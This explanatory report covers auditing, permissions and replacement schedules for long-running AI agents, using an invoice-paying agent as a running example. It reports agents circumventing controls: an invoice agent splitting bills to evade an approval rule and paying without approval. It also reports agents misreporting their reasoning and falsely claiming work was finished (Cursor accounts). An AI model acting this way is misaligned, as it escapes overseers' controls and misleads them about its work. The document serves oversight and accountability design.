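Even the exact text may not include everything that influenced the model. To save time, servers keep a KV cache of intermediate results from text they have already processed. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study of seven families of open models in which these results stayed on the server after a rollback. The leftover results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. After rolling back an agent, the operator should therefore record whether the server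 cleared its cache.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a short record whenever information moves, including when the agent reads something, saves a memory or acts. For a compaction, the record lists which rules and identifiers survived and links to the full transcript. For an action, it lists the approval and the pieces of text that influenced the action, so an auditor can follow the links back from there.

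The test used 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a rule dropped by compaction or an approval used twice. The table shows how often auditors using each kind of record found the exact step where the fault began.

| Record | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's operations | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% |
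| Transfer records without links between pieces of text | 48.3% |
| Transfer records without approvals and cache IDs | 65.0% |
| Transfer records without a comparison of text before and after rewriting | 83.3% |

The last figure looks mild because only 20 of the 120 faults were rules lost in compaction. An auditor who traced none of those 20 but all of the others would still score 83.3%.

Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to reveal, so the 98.3% figure would probably be lower in real use. Ordinary logs also gave poor results on a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, where the best of three early methods found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases.

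The records are small, averaging 524 bytes each. If the invoice agent generated ten per invoice, it would produce about 19 megabytes in 90 days, plus the full texts the records point to. Checking whether a summary has kept the meaning of a rule takes more compute because it requires another model call.

### One long log or several short ones

If the operator extends the invoice agent, the auditor gets one log with one ID and one sequence of events, so a search for a supplier's name covers the whole run. But by day 60 the model has worked from about 15 context windows, and the log may mark the boundaries between them only with timestamps.

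Replacement creates clearer boundaries because a successor starts at a known time, with a new session and a handoff note that the operator can keep. Replacement is also a natural time to record the agent's version. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes a configuration with a version number, covering the model, the system prompt and the tools. The number goes up whenever any of these changes, and old versions remain available. An operator can pin a session to one version, as Anthropic shows in a worked example.

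A version number identifies the system prompt but not the instructions people give during the run. The day 22 instruction to hold payments to the freight company would appear only as a message in the log. An auditor also can't tell from the version number whether that message was still in the agent's context window on day 60.

Boundaries between agents also help an auditor trace changes to saved files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a memory creates a new immutable version, which the service links to the session that made it. Every change made in a single 90-day session has the same session ID, but if three successive agents each have their own session, the auditor can use the ID to see which of them wrote a false entry.

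However, replacement can put a cause and its effect in different records. Suppose an auditor wants to trace something from day 1 to day 60, and each compaction or handoff preserves a traceable link with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. An extended agent has been through about 15 compactions. An agent replaced on day 31 has about as many breaks in total, because its successor compacts too. With a new agent every day, there are 59 handoffs. The chances of an unbroken trail are

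$$0.95^{15}\approx 46\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{59}\approx 5\%$$

The 95% figure is invented, but a long chain of short runs clearly needs very reliable links. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping records coherent across several agents to whoever runs the software that coordinates them, which for the invoice agent is the operator.

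Review time also limits how many boundaries are useful. Twelve million tokens are roughly nine million words, which would take a person about 600 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A 3,000-word handoff note takes 12 minutes. The developer behind slhck.info gave up compaction for long tasks because it was too hard to see which assumptions had survived. He now has each agent write a handoff document, which he stores with the code and reads before the next session starts, but he still finds that human review is the bottleneck. Over 90 days, the invoice agent's operator would have two notes to read with monthly replacement and 89 with daily replacement, which would take about 18 hours.

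### Notes and explanations as evidence

A handoff note is good evidence of what its writer wrote on a certain date and what the successor received, but much weaker evidence of what happened. If the writer noted that a manager approved a payment, the auditor still has to find the approval.

The note shows at most what its writer believed. A gap in it proves very little, because the writer may not have known the missing fact, may have thought it unimportant, or may have run out of space. In some of Liu's hardest small worlds, only about a quarter of the relevant facts appeared correctly in later notes.

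The auditor can also ask the agent why it made a payment. The answer may contain a useful lead, such as the date of an email, but it does not prove that the stated reason caused the payment. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the audit records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The model also produces its explanation from the text it has when asked, which may no longer include what it relied on if a compaction has happened since the payment. A successor that tries to explain its predecessor's payment can only interpret the records, as the auditor could.

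Reasoning that the model wrote before the payment is better evidence because it could have influenced the decision, though it may be incomplete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log such reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information.

An experiment can provide stronger evidence of cause. The auditor restores the text from just before the payment in several copies of the session, changes one sentence in half of them, and counts how many copies in each half make the payment. Chen used a similar method to show that a missing rule caused violations. The auditor needs several copies because a model can respond differently to the same text. The experiment works only if the operator saved that text and the model is still available.

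### An unapproved payment on day 60

Suppose a manager approves a $6,400 bill from a maintenance contractor on day 29, in an email that covers only that bill. On day 31, before the new month's work begins, the invoice agent summarises the run so far and writes that "the manager has approved the maintenance contractor's bills". This text becomes the compaction summary if the operator is extending the agent, or the successor's handoff note if the operator is replacing it.

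On day 60 the contractor bills $6,900, and the agent pays without asking anyone. The approval rule has been in the system message throughout.

Suppose an agent pays a contractor's bill without approval because it has read that the contractor's bills already had approval. An auditor who has only the log of events finds the rule, one approval for one earlier bill, and a payment with no approval, and would probably conclude that the agent ignored a rule it could see. The operator might then restate the rule more firmly, which would not correct what the agent had read about the approval.

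Shah and Kathrotia call this kind of error "authority collapse", in which a rewritten memory keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use. They cite a study that found it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with the authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Ding and colleagues likewise argue that external actions must remain traceable to the stored state that authorised them, which in this case is one sentence.

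With the right records, the auditor can work backwards:

1. Match the bank's record of the payment to the tool call in the log, and confirm that no approval covers it.
2. Rebuild the context window at that moment from the system message, the summary written on day 58 and everything since.
3. Find the sentence about the contractor, and follow it back through the summaries of days 54, 50, 46, 42, 38 and 34 to day 31.
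4. Compare the text of day 31 with what its writer could read, including the email of day 29.
5. Correct the sentence in copies of the day 60 window, and see whether they now ask for approval.

The table lists the records this requires under each option.

| What the auditor needs | If the operator extended the agent | If the operator replaced it on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| The payment and any approval | Bank records and the session log | Bank records and the successor's log |
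| The text in view on day 60 | System message, day 58 summary and later events | The same items from the successor's session |
| The path of the error | Every compaction summary from day 31 to day 58 | The handoff note and every summary the successor worked from |
| The evidence behind the day 31 text | The day 28 summary and the log of days 29 and 30 | The same items from the predecessor's session |
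| The version and instructions | The configuration history and all messages from people | Both agents' configurations, messages to either agent and the rules the operator gave the successor |
| Saved files | Every version of each file, with its date | The same, with the session that wrote each version |

Replacement makes the text from day 31 easier to find, because it is a dated note rather than one of many compactions. But an operator may delete the predecessor's session once the successor is working. The auditor would then have the false sentence and would need to look for the original approval in the manager's mailbox.

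The note can also be lost, because Anthropic may delete past versions of a memory after 30 days, although it always keeps recent ones. If the successor has since edited the note, the original could be gone by day 62, when the auditor starts work. The operator should export the original on day 31 and keep it with both session logs for at least as long as the law requires.

A better record could also have prevented the payment. Suppose the payment tool had required an approval number for each bill above $5,000. The agent could not have gotten one from the sentence in its summary, so the tool would have refused the payment on day 60 and logged the attempt.

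## Who holds permissions and who answers after a replacement

A payment tool that requires an approval number also has to check which agent is making the request. If the operator replaces the invoice agent on day 30, the predecessor's permission to pay should end, and the successor should receive its own. The promise to pay the packaging supplier by day 35 should carry over unchanged. The manufacturer remains responsible for the bills the predecessor split, whichever agent is running.

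A careless handover can mix these up, because the predecessor's notes may contain all of them as ordinary sentences.

### Copied memory and copied permission

Suppose an agent's notes include "I may pay bills up to $5,000 without asking." This describes only what that agent was allowed to do, even when a successor or a copy on a test machine reads it. Zhao and Zhao note that an unauthorised copy with the same memories can still be useful as a replica or a separate descendant, but somebody has to decide what it may do.

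*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent allowed to spend 100 units and run one process. It produces two successors with harmless code changes, and each passes a check that it stays within the original limits. If each then receives the original grant, together they can spend 200 units and run two processes, although nobody approved an increase.

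Splitting permissions can also create a power that nobody granted. If one successor can read confidential data and the other can send messages outside the company, the two together can leak the data.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to treat a grant as a fixed sum that agents divide and use up. A ledger outside the agents' control keeps the account. For each grant,

$$c+\sum_{g} b_g \;\le\; b^{\text{grant}}$$

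where *c* is everything that past and present agents have spent under the grant, and *b*<sub>g</sub> is what active agent *g* can still spend. Say the invoice agent has spent $540,000 of its $600,000 when the operator replaces it. The successor can then spend $60,000 before the month ends. With a fresh copy of the budget it could take the month's total to $1,140,000. Two successors would have to share the $60,000, and in Zhu and Wang's prototype only one of them could hold the permission to pay suppliers at all.

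The next month's $600,000 would need a separate grant. Under this protocol, someone the agent's proposer does not control has to issue it while no agent is active, so the end of the month is a convenient time for a replacement.

### Replacement as one indivisible step

If the operator activates the successor first and fences the predecessor second, a crash in between leaves two agents that can pay. Zhu and Wang put both changes into a single transaction:

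1. The ledger registers the successor under a new identity, with no permissions yet.
2. Someone whom the successor's proposer does not control reviews the successor and approves it.
3. The ledger reserves what the successor will receive, out of what the predecessor has left. From now on it refuses new spending by the predecessor.
4. One transaction fences the predecessor and activates the successor.
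5. A program called a broker, which every payment must pass through, checks each request against the ledger before sending it.

A crash before step 4 leaves the predecessor as the official agent, and a crash afterwards leaves the successor. However, the reservation can outlast a crash, and the prototype has no timer to release it, so payments may stop until someone resolves the handover.

The fence takes effect at the fifth step. Suppose the predecessor's process froze on day 29 with a payment ready to send, and resumes on day 31. If the operator has only marked the predecessor as retired in a database, and its bank token still works, the bank will pay. A fence has to block the request at the last point it passes on its way out, and it can't recall a payment that has already been sent.

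Most operators have no such ledger, but they can get much of the benefit by stopping the predecessor, revoking its token, and confirming that the bank refuses that token before issuing one to the successor. During the switch, no agent can pay bills for a few minutes, but that matters far less than two agents paying the same bill.

### Rollback and revocation

He and Yu's rule for rollback keeps permissions current when old records are restored, and a similar rule applies to money. Zhu and Wang call each agent in a line of succession a generation. If the operator restores the invoice agent's code from day 12, the ledger records the result as a new generation with a new sequence number, even if the files are identical to the old ones. The new generation needs fresh approval, and everything spent since day 12 still counts against the budget.

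Revocation has to reach agents that got their permission from the one in question. Each generation carries a mark of its own and the marks of all its ancestors:

$$A_g = A_{\text{parent}(g)} \cup \{a_g\}, \qquad g \text{ may act only if } A_g \cap \mathrm{Cut} = \varnothing$$

The operator revokes an agent by adding its mark to the set Cut, from which nobody can remove it. The broker then refuses every agent that carries the mark. A descendant that was offline at the time does not need to be notified, because the broker will refuse its next payment.

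An ordinary replacement fences the predecessor but leaves the successor's inherited permission intact. Suppose the invoice agent's successor works for a month, and an auditor then discovers that the predecessor got its permission through a forged approval. Revoking the predecessor would stop the successor too. An operator replacing an agent that misbehaved may therefore prefer to give the successor a separate grant from the start, so that later findings about the predecessor don't interrupt payments.

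### What the proofs assume and the tests covered

Zhu and Wang prove that budgets hold across replacements and forks, that revocation reaches every descendant, and that predecessor and successor never hold the same permission at once. The proofs rest on ten assumptions. In brief:

- Every protected action passes through a broker, which checks the agent's current standing and whether anyone has revoked an ancestor.
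- Nobody can forge identities or approvals, and a successor's approval comes from a party that its proposer does not control.
- Nobody can rewrite the ledger, which knows every descendant and makes each change completely or not at all.
- A transfer never gives successors more than the predecessor had left.
- The description of an action keeps every detail that the rules depend on.
- Repeating a payment request under the same identifier doesn't pay twice.

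The invoice agent could easily break the first assumption. If it can reach the bank's website with a saved password, the ledger's record of what it may spend no longer constrains it. The assumption about descriptions is easier to overlook. A broker that receives only the amount of each payment would approve the split payments, and this would be consistent with the proofs because its policy doesn't cover bills.

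The tests used 32 prepared cases, of which 14 were legitimate and 18 were violations. Zhu and Wang compared their protocol with simplified versions of four other rules.

| Rule for deciding what a successor may do | Cases judged correctly | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust any agent whose session is still live | 14 of 32 | Accepted all 18 violations |
| Accept only an exact copy of the predecessor | 18 of 32 | Refused all 14 legitimate cases |
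| Revoke along recorded chains of delegation | 23 of 32 | Missed weakened controls, copied budgets, overlaps and rollbacks |
| Check each successor against a fixed limit | 29 of 32 | Missed copied permissions and two violations inherited through an ancestor |
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | 32 of 32 | None |

The prototype's perfect score shows that it follows its specification, but the protocol's own designers chose the cases, so the score doesn't measure how often real agents would run into these problems. The plain check against a fixed limit already got 29 cases right, but the three it missed are the kind that replacing an agent produces.

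The crash test is more informative about the software. Zhu and Wang killed the program at 16 points during a handover. It recovered to the state before the handover 12 times and to the state after it four times, and never left both agents or neither agent active. They also attached the prototype to two existing agent systems, and in both it refused the old version once the new one had taken over. All of these tests ran on local files, and none involved a bank or any other outside service. The prototype also doesn't verify callers' identities.

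### Changing the company that supplies the agent

An invoice agent from a different supplier can connect to the same mailbox and bank as the one it replaces and still treat the company's rules differently. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, notes that "approved" means different things in different products. In DeepSeek's harness, an approval can cover one tool call. In OpenAI's Codex, it can cover a category of commands for a whole session. Amazon's AgentCore can let an action through because it matches a policy, with no person involved. An operator who copies a field marked "approved" from one product to another might turn permission for one payment into permission for every payment.

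Majid proposes a Host Governance Contract (HGC), a set of eight obligations for the host, the company-side system that enforces the company's policies. The agent software, whoever supplies it, only proposes actions. The host decides which actions are allowed and sends the approved ones itself. It also keeps records of which agent the company accepted, whose authority the agent works under, the exact action proposed, the decision on it, and any information the host has about the outcome.

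Majid's main example resembles the invoice agent's work. A manager approves a purchase order, and the agent then changes the delivery address, so the host asks for a new approval. The host sends the order, but the connection fails before any reply arrives. The company then switches to an agent from another supplier, which proposes the same purchase under a new number. An idempotency key would not catch the duplicate, because the second order has a different key. The host holds the second order because the outcome of the first is unknown. A search of the purchasing system then finds the first order, and the host marks the second as superseded.

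By default, one unknown outcome blocks every controlled action in the run, so a single lost reply from the bank would hold up all 40 of the invoice agent's daily bills. The host may narrow the block, for instance to payments on the same bill, if it can verify from its own records that the other actions are unrelated. The host also sends each action at most once, as with the AWS setting of that name, so a crash can leave a payment unsent. Majid accepts this as better than paying twice.

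A change of supplier preserves the company's control if six conditions hold:

1. Each operation keeps its meaning, so "pay invoice" doesn't begin to include advance payments.
2. Nobody's permissions grow, and no new company receives data without a separate decision.
3. Approved actions keep their identifiers, and the new agent can't use a spent one again.
4. Each approval still shows who or what gave it, under which policy and for how long.
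5. An unknown outcome stays unknown until there is evidence.
6. Unfinished work, holds and the fence around the old agent all survive the change.

The second condition is easy to miss. A new model supplier will see the manufacturer's contracts and its suppliers' bank details as soon as the agent reads them, even if the agent never makes a payment.

Majid gives short arguments for HGC's safety and proposes 13 tests, but reports no implementation or measurements. Like Zhu and Wang's proofs, HGC's guarantees hold only where the agent has no other route to the outside.

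### Permissions that pile up

An agent extended in place can collect permissions one at a time, with no event that prompts anyone to review them, whereas a successor can be given too many at once.

Suppose the invoice agent's session lasts 90 days. On day 8, 30 supplier accounts need new numbers because of a bank merger, so a manager lets the agent change suppliers' bank details "for this session". The job takes an afternoon. If sessions lasted an hour, the approval would expire by the evening. Instead, the agent can still change any supplier's bank details on day 80, and a forged email might trick it into doing so.

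According to Majid's description of the documentation, Codex also lets the agent request an even longer-lasting approval, a persistent rule for commands that begin in a certain way. Each rule may be sensible when somebody grants it. Nobody appears to have measured how fast these rules accumulate in long-running agents, or how often an unused one leads to harm, so any estimate of the risk is a guess.

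Replacement helps only if the operator bases the successor's permissions on the job it has to do. Copying the predecessor's list would give the bank-details permission to an agent that has even less reason to hold it. An operator who extends the agent can do the same review every month by listing each permission with the date of its last use. An expiry date on every temporary permission would be more dependable, because the permission would end even if everybody forgot about it.

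### Giving an agent an identity others can check

After a replacement, someone outside the company may need to know which agent did what. An accountability record links each action to an agent version, a grant of permission and a responsible person or organisation. This record requires the agent to have an identity that the bank and the company's own systems can verify.

Official work on such identities is still early. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute, consists mostly of open questions, including what information an agent's identity needs, whether that information should be fixed or change with the task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April, including on auditing and on non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action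 even if they later deny it.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. So US operators do not yet have a finished NIST standard to follow here.

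The operator can use one permanent identifier for the job and a new one for each agent that does it. If the bank saw only "invoice agent" all year, it couldn't refuse the predecessor and accept the successor. But if nothing linked each agent to the one before it, nobody could easily follow the manufacturer's payments from month to month.

Singapore's advice goes further. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and updated it in June. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the first version, from January, advised organisations to tie each agent to a human user or department that authorises its actions. For the invoice agent, that department would be accounts payable, which still exists on day 31. The January version also stressed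 that people remain accountable for what agents do.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union has binding rules, but the strictest apply only to AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system can fall into this class if it is used in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, or justice and democratic processes. AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products can also qualify. Paying suppliers fits neither description, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if the personnel department began using it to rank job applicants.

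For high-risk systems, the Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Duty | Who has it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it records events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | The system's lifetime |
| Keep the automatic logs under its control (Article 19) | Provider | Six months |
| Keep the automatic logs (Article 26) | Deployer | Six months |
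| Keep the system's documentation (Article 18) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |

The wording on automatic recording comes from the European Commission's *Article 12*, and the text of Article 19 is on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Record Keeping*, a guide to the Act, gives the minimum for deployers. The ten-year period for documentation comes from Flux Point Studios, which sells compliance software. Six months is a minimum, and the right period can be longer depending on the system's purpose. Other laws, such as tax rules, may also require records from an agent that the Act doesn't cover.

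None of these four duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since the summer, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

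If the invoice agent had been high-risk, an operator who deleted its predecessor's log on day 31 would have violated the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The Act regulates AI systems, and a system can keep running while one agent in it replaces another.

### Whether a new model makes a new system

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the EU AI Act's requirements, before it goes into use. After a "substantial modification", it counts as a new system and needs another assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose the assessment covered.

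A new model can meet this test, but doesn't always. In one of CERRE's examples, the vendor of a tool that screens job applications replaces the underlying model with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes noticeably. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such updates. A provider that expects to change models every few months therefore has a reason to describe those changes, and their limits, in the first assessment. If the EU's general guide to product rules is followed here too, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect, even after a substantial modification.

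The legal distinction between substantial and other modifications doesn't match the distinction between replacing an agent and extending it. A successor with the same model, tools and purpose may not count as a modification at all, while giving an existing agent a new model may count as a substantial one. Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning in use are not substantial if the provider defined them in advance. CERRE applies this rule to learning from user interactions. It is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that changes by adding to a memory store, and a provider could reasonably ask before relying on it.

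CERRE leaves open how the Act would apply if an agent with broad abilities took on high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. The Act's rule for such cases depends on identifying a person or company that changed the system's purpose. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on these points. Companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to CERRE's series. They have an interest in a narrow definition of substantial modification, but CERRE's account of the legal test follows the text of the Act.

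### Responsibility after an agent has ended

Replacing a faulty agent leaves its past mistakes to be corrected. The invoice agent split bills to avoid a rule, and its operator has replaced it with one that has clean instructions. Removing the old agent prevents only its future payments. No manager has yet reviewed the bills it split, and one of them may have been wrong. The old agent owns nothing from which it could repay a supplier. The operator chose that agent, gave it the bank token and left large payments waiting for days, so the operator has to put things right.

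Both technical designs preserve the record of what an agent has already done. In Zhu and Wang's ledger, fencing an agent cancels its remaining spending authority, but its past spending stays on the account under its own identity. Under Majid's rules, an upgrade may not change the record of which agent did earlier work, and no one may claim that cancelling a task reversed a payment.

People and companies can share responsibility. If a bug in the harness made the agent pay a bill twice, the harness's supplier may owe the manufacturer compensation. If a manager told the agent to hurry large bills through, the manager may share responsibility too. The ended agent's records are the main evidence for deciding who is responsible.

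Replacement can add responsibility. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties. This could happen to a business that bought a recruitment agent and then connected a different model to it.

### The minimum record

The operator needs a record of the replacement that settles who may act, what the company still owes and who is responsible for past actions. It can be short because the logs hold the detail. The table shows an example record for the invoice agent on day 30, with some further details invented.

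| Item | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Agents | Agent 1 stopped at 18:00. Agent 2 started at 18:20. Model and configuration version of each |
| New permission | Pay matched bills up to $5,000 each, counting all payments on a bill together. $60,000 left this month. From day 31, $600,000 under a new grant that ends on day 60. The finance director signed both |
| Old permission | Agent 1's bank token ended at 18:05, and the bank refused a test request at 18:10. Nobody renewed the permission to change suppliers' bank details |
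| Standing rules | A manager approves any bill above $5,000. No payments to the freight company until it signs its new contract |
| Promises | Pay the packaging supplier for the rush order by day 35 (email of day 13) |
| Approvals still valid | The maintenance contractor's bill for $6,400, and no other bill (email of day 29) |
| Uncertain or pending actions | One transfer of $1,300 without a reply from the bank, with its idempotency key: do not resend. Second $4,500 payment on a $9,000 bill: on hold for a manager |
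| Open work | Dispute over the damaged pallets, with $3,000 withheld, two unanswered emails and the carrier's report |
| Known faults | Agent 1 split bills from day 24. List of those bills, for managers to review |
| Responsible people | The head of accounts payable answers for the payments of both agents |
| Evidence | Location of agent 1's log, summaries and saved files, and the earliest date for deleting them |

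Passwords and tokens don't belong in the record. When passing it to the successor, the operator can also leave out the parts about evidence and responsible people, which the successor doesn't need. Agent 1 may draft the entries on open work, since it knows that work best, but a person should check the entries on permissions and approvals against their sources and sign them.

The entry for a promise does not give agent 2 permission to carry it out. If the rush order costs $6,000, the manufacturer still owes the packaging supplier the money by day 35, but agent 2 still needs a manager's approval before paying it.

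## How long to run an agent before replacing it

A good record makes a replacement orderly, but the operator still has to decide when to replace the agent. The operator could replace the invoice agent every month, after every bill, or only when something goes wrong. Developers who run agents for hours or weeks have chosen very different intervals, and the best choice depends on how an agent's risk of failure changes as it works.

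### What developers do

The resets Anthropic added for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped it from rushing to finish near its context limit, which the company calls "context anxiety". But they made the harness more complicated, and every run took longer and used more tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't rush this way, so Anthropic went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction.

Anthropic treats this as one example of how a harness's assumptions about a model's weaknesses go out of date. To find the outdated parts, an engineer first cut the harness back radically, but then could neither match the old results nor tell which missing part had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. An operator who inherits a harness with hourly resets can likewise switch off only the resets and compare the results.

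A newer model can still need regular resets. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 control a body on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task. With compaction alone, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The researchers therefore reset the session every hour, warning the agent five minutes beforehand so it could update its memory files. They expect later agents not to need these resets.

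An agent with no task has little reason to stay busy, so the idling is weaker evidence about an agent with 40 invoices to handle each day. Resets did not end the idling completely. In hour 17 of one run, an agent declared that it was resting and answered several prompts to continue by sending only a full stop. Cloos and colleagues give no figures for how much the resets helped.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also relies on fresh starts. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes hundreds of agents that spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Planners created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each new cycle started fresh, but Lin says the system still needed periodic fresh starts "to combat drift and tunnel vision". He also found that Opus 4.5 tended to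 stop early and take shortcuts. This is compatible with Anthropic's experience, because Lin doesn't link the habit to the context limit and his projects were much larger.

Cursor also tried a lead agent that ran continuously. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes several protections against drift, including reminders, automatic summaries and a notes file that the agent rewrote instead of adding to. The agent still paused at random, stopped giving out work and said it had finished when it hadn't. Lin attributes this to the agent having too many jobs at once, including planning, reviewing and merging, rather than to the length of its run. In the final design, each worker completes one task, writes a handoff for the planners and ends, while the planners keep running. Neither account measures how much the fresh starts contributed.

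The "Ralph" loop replaces the agent after every task. *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (Huntley, 2025) describes a one-line program that repeatedly gives a coding agent the same prompt. Each time, the agent starts with a new context window, reads the plan and specifications from files, completes one item and updates the plan. Huntley admits that rereading the specifications each time is wasteful, but he accepts this because he finds that results get worse as the window fills.

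Dex (2026) says in *A Brief History of Ralph* that the point of Huntley's loop, which replaces the agent, is to give small pieces of work separate context windows, not to run an agent forever. He complains that Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* plugin misses this point. The plugin extends an agent in place by stopping its session from ending and feeding it the prompt again.

In the most careful measurements, an agent did about as well in one long session as when it started fresh for each task. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev had GPT-5.4 work through 89 terminal tasks in a single session of 80 million tokens. It succeeded on 68.25% of them, averaged over five runs, compared with 68.40% with a fresh session for each. On three other sets of tasks, the two methods differed by at most three percentage points, which is within the normal variation between runs.

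Their harness had the agent label each stretch of work as exploration or action, and note which exploration each action relied on. Whenever the history exceeded 80,000 tokens, a program deleted old material instead of using ordinary compaction. It started with completed actions, because their results were already in the files, and never deleted the user's messages. This would suit most of the invoice agent's payments, which the ledger records, but it could delete from the history the email in which the agent promised to pay the packaging supplier.

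The tasks were also independent, so the long session gained little from its memory and the fresh agents needed no handoff. The result shows that a long session need not do harm, but not that continuity helped. In a separate trial with connected tasks on the Linux kernel, the agent got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator, and a person had to help it.

These differences between models may depend on how strong each model is. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained one model to edit the context of other agents during web research. Stronger agents did better when the trained model preserved more of their history, while weaker ones needed heavier compression to keep reasoning reliably. An operator who moves to a stronger model therefore has a reason to try longer runs.

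### A rule from machine maintenance

Factories face a similar choice with machine parts. A planned replacement costs money, but a breakdown usually costs more. Barlow and Hunter published a mathematical treatment of the problem in 1960. In 1995 Huang and colleagues applied the idea to computer programs and called it software rejuvenation. A program that runs for months may slow down or crash because, for example, it never releases some of the memory it uses. Restarting the program in time frees that memory before the program fails.

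Under an age-replacement rule, the operator replaces an agent when it fails or when it has worked for *T* hours, whichever comes first. The average cost per hour over many such runs is

$$C(T)=\frac{c_f\,F(T)+c_p\,[1-F(T)]}{\int_0^T [1-F(t)]\,dt}$$

*F*(*T*) is the probability that an agent fails within *T* hours, so 1 − *F*(*T*) is the probability that it reaches its planned replacement. A failure costs *c*<sub>f</sub>, including the cost of starting a successor, and a planned handoff costs *c*<sub>p</sub>. The numerator is therefore the average cost of one run. The denominator, in which *t* runs from 0 to *T*, is the average length of a run.

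The rule depends on the failure rate *h*(*t*), the chance per hour that an agent fails given that it has worked properly for *t* hours. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. According to *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026), exactly one replacement interval is best if the failure rate keeps rising without limit.

### An invented example

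Suppose a planned handoff costs 1 unit, perhaps an hour of an employee's time, and a failure costs 10. Suppose also that failure times follow a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for how long things last:

$$F(t)=1-e^{-(t/s)^k},\qquad h(t)=\frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k-1}$$

The scale *s* sets how long agents typically last, and the shape *k* determines whether the failure rate rises over time (*k* above 1), stays constant (*k* = 1), or falls (*k* below 1). In an invented example with *k* = 2 and *s* = 20 hours, the failure rate after *t* hours of work is *t*/200 per hour, or 0.5% per hour after one hour and 5% per hour after ten.

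The best interval is about 6.7 hours. By then 10.6% of agents have failed, so an average run costs 10 × 0.106 + 1 × 0.894, or about 1.96 units. It lasts 6.46 hours, so it costs 0.30 units per hour. Replacing the agent every hour costs 1.02 units per hour, nearly all of it for handoffs. Never scheduling a replacement costs 10 units every 17.7 hours on average, or 0.56 units per hour.

To see where the 6.7 hours comes from, consider an operator deciding whether to let the agent continue a little longer. The risk is that the run ends in a failure costing 10 instead of a handoff costing 1. That extra risk costs (*c*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>p</sub>)*h*(*t*) per hour. While it is below the average cost per hour, continuing brings the average down. The best time to stop is when the two are equal:

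$$(c_f-c_p)\,h(T^*)=C(T^*)$$

At 6.7 hours the failure rate is about 3.4% per hour, and nine times that is 0.30.

The operator doesn't need to find the best interval exactly, since any interval between 4 and 12 hours costs at most 15% more. The costs of a handoff and a failure matter more. If a handoff cost 3 units, the best interval would double to about 13.6 hours. If a handoff cost 1 unit and a failure only 2, the best interval would be about 22 hours and would save just 3% over having no schedule.

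### When a timer doesn't pay

If the failure rate is a constant *λ*, the formula simplifies to

$$C(T)=\lambda c_f+\lambda c_p\,\frac{1-F(T)}{F(T)}$$

The first term is the losses from failures, which are the same whatever the interval. The second is the losses from planned handoffs, which shrink towards zero as the interval grows. Total losses are therefore lowest with no scheduled replacement. An agent that has worked for 50 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, so replacing it has no benefit.

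Scheduled replacement does even worse when the failure rate falls as an agent runs, because each replacement swaps an agent that has survived its riskiest hours for one that hasn't. The table shows the cost per hour for three shapes, with the same costs as before and an average time to failure of 17.7 hours in every column.

| Planned interval | Rising rate (*k* = 2) | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.5) |
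|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.02 | 1.54 | 4.45 |
| 3 hours | 0.40 | 0.87 | 2.42 |
| 6.7 hours | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.62 |
| 12 hours | 0.35 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
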